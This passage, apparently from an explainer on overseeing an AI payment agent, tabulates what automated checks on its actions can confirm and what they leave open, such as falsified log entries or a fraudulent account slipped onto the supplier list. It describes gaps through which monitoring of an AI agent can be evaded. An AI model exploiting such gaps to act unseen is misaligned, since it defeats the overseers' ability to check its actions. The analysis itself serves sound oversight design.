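| Wrong account | The account is on the supplier list | Whether the list is up to date and genuine |
| Skipped check | A record of the check exists before payment | Whether the check was thorough enough |
| Forbidden file | The computer's access record shows no forbidden file | Which files to forbid |
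| False log entry | The log matches the bank's record | What happened where no second record exists |

If a fraudster got a false account onto the supplier list, the agent could pay it without breaking the second rule. The agent could also follow all five rules and still make a poor decision, such as paying a supplier early when the firm will need the cash next week. To judge that decision, the overseer has to weigh forecasts and arguments that no proof checker can settle.
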